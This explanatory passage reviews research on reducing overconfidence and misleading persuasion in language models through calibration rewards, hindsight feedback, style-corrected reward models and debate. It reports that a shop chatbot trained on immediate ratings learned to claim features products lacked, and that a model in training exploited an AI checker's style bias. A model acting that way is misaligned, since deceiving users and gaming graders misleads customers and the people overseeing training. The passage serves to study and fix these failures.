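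Not every penalty for miscalibration has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, stated with 40% confidence, would earn an average reward of −0.27. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model would get more reward for giving the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which often left too little information for a confident answer. With the new reward, the expected calibration error on similar questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

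On six other sets of questions, training on correctness alone increased the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward reduced it to 0.21. Neither reward used anyone's preferences. So overconfidence in a finished model could come from training on maths problems or quizzes that reward lucky guesses, rather than from raters who like confident prose.

In one variant of the method, the researchers first showed the model 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but substantially reduced accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. The reward is also limited to questions with known answers, so it could cover whether vitamin C prevents colds but not whether a user was right to be angry with a friend.

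Later work changes how the model learns what confidence to state. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible answers are.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

In the simulated shop, a customer judged the conversation before finding out whether the product was suitable, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have. The same researchers' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has the simulated customer choose the better conversation only after deciding what to buy and learning whether the purchase meets the requirement.

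Two hundred people tried the resulting chatbots, half of them using each version:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| customers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

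The two versions had the same starting model, training method and kind of simulated customer, but differed in whether the customer knew the outcome when voting. This is good evidence that missing information caused the harm in this setting, since a preference for false claims would have persisted even when customers knew the outcome. In the first row, people rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one before they knew the outcome, so thumbs-up clicks are a poor safeguard.

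Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be perfect. A chatbot can persuade a customer to expect a good result, but it can't influence a simulation that has no access to the conversation. Errors in the simulation may teach the chatbot something wrong, but they don't give it an incentive to mislead.

Training on hindsight also helped a little outside shopping. It raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.50 on the hallucination tests, which training on immediate feedback had barely affected.

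Outcomes are harder to simulate in medicine. A shop simulation only needs data on whether a television has 8K resolution, but a health simulation would need data on whether a treatment works. A developer with that data could check the chatbot's claims directly. Using real outcomes avoids this problem, but they arrive late, and many users never report them. A person who takes vitamin C and stays well for a month may also wrongly credit the tablets.

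### Taking style out of the reward

If raters reward a confident style, developers can try to remove style from the reward. In the worked example with four kinds of answer, setting the reward for style to zero raises accuracy after training from 52% to 69%. Raising the reward for accuracy from 0.2 to 1.0, with the reward for style unchanged, raises it to 84%. Removing the reward for style may therefore only partly restore accuracy when raters can't check the facts.

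Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, come closest to removing assertiveness. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to identical answers and found that reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even when the dataset marked the answer as worse. Models also reported high confidence far more often after RLHF or DPO training than before.

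To correct the reward model, they gave every chosen and rejected answer a high-confidence and a low-confidence version. They then trained it to minimise

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The reward model learns to score good answers higher when they express confidence and bad answers higher when they express doubt. Leng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model with this corrected reward. On a set of maths problems, its calibration error was 6.4 percentage points lower than with standard RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Across six datasets, calibration improved and accuracy stayed about the same or rose.

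The method needs no answer key because it treats the answer raters chose as the good one. This is also its main weakness, since if raters chose the false answer about vitamin C, the corrected reward model would learn to reward high confidence in it. A confidence number at the end of an answer is also much simpler to correct than an assertive tone, which runs through every sentence.

Length is easier to measure. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one kept independent of it, and uses only the second for reinforcement learning. Researchers can also pair answers of similar length before training. Both teams that rewarded checked facts did this in their DPO comparisons, because accurate answers tend to be shorter and the model might otherwise learn brevity instead of accuracy. A correction for formatting could work the way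 LMArena's style control does for ratings.

These methods can penalise useful detail, as LMArena's correction can. They can also push a model towards a different shortcut, as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did.

Raters can also score style and accuracy separately. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA had raters score answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then choose the better of two. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did slightly better on a standard test than one trained on all five scores (93.0 against 92.4). But that test measures how often a reward model picks the answer marked as better, so the result doesn't show whether giving correctness more weight would make a language model more accurate.

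NVIDIA's data cleaning could reduce accuracy. For each pair, it kept the three most similar votes, which helped raise agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If three raters mildly preferred the cheerful answer about vitamin C and a fourth, a nurse, strongly preferred the accurate one, the procedure would discard the nurse's vote.

### Do AI graders share the taste for confident prose?

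Most of these repairs use an AI system as a judge, so they can replace one set of biases with another. In one example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised an AI judge's quality rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The judge gave more weight to detail, and training on such ratings made long answers less accurate.

AI graders may be worse than people in some respects. ChatGPT-5 was much more likely than human participants to choose an unqualified scientific claim over a hedged one. Wang and colleagues found that their human raters preferred the second answer by only five percentage points. The paper cites estimates of 25% to 75% for order effects in GPT-4 and Claude. Those estimates date from 2023, and the human margin may be partly due to better answers appearing second.

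The task given to an AI grader makes a large difference. A narrow question, with the evidence supplied, leaves less room for bias toward certain styles. Chen, Asai and colleagues' checker worked well when it read the retrieved pages and only had to detect contradictions with them. When the same checker had to give a factuality score from 0 to 10, the model in training learned to exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles.

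### Evidence from small models

Researchers tested the factual, calibration and hindsight rewards, and Leng and colleagues' corrected reward, only on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably far larger. They store more facts, so they may make fewer errors for these rewards to remove and may need to say "I don't know" less often. They may also be better at producing claims that a checker can't refute.

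Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the all-or-nothing reward on models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. It reduced false claims in long answers by 28 points in the smaller model and 24 points in the larger one. It reduced wrong short answers by 27 and 33 points, respectively. The benefit didn't clearly shrink with size, but this range is too narrow to predict what would happen in a much larger model.

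### When persuasion helps people find the truth

The repairs discussed so far try to make persuasive style less rewarding. Debate instead has models compete to persuade a judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool marked quotations that matched the text, so the judge could at least trust that those quotations were real.

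Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the debate nor the story. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model judge found most convincing, without telling that judge which answer was correct. This made judges more accurate.

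The finding that more persuasive debaters help the judge seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, who used questions from the same dataset and found that more convincing arguments misled people. But their model argued alone and could invent quotations without being caught. In a debate, the side with the right answer can quote the passage that refutes the other side, and more persuasive debaters are better at finding that passage. Greater persuasiveness helps the judge only if it helps the side with the right answer more than the other side.

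Later experiments also suggest that having an opponent matters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used reinforcement learning to train models to win debates, and AI judges became more accurate. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found that AI judges did better with debates than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But judges reliably did better with debate than with no help only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results on other tasks, such as maths, were mixed.

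An opponent isn't enough if the judge can't check the evidence. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a plausible falsehood next to an explained correction, a setup similar to a one-round debate, and the workers often failed to pick the truth on difficult topics. They had no verified quotations, and there was no second round for one side to answer the other. Showing raters critiques, as Bulian and colleagues did with answers about climate, supplies some of what these workers lacked.

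In preference training, a developer could let raters watch a short debate about each pair of answers before they vote. If the debates helped more raters recognise the accurate answer, training would reward accuracy more, even if the raters' taste in style stayed the same. The debate experiments measured how well judges chose between two answers when one was known to be right, but they didn't test whether training a chatbot on those choices made its ordinary answers more accurate. Many health questions also can't be settled by a single text, so both sides could support their case with genuine quotations from different trials.
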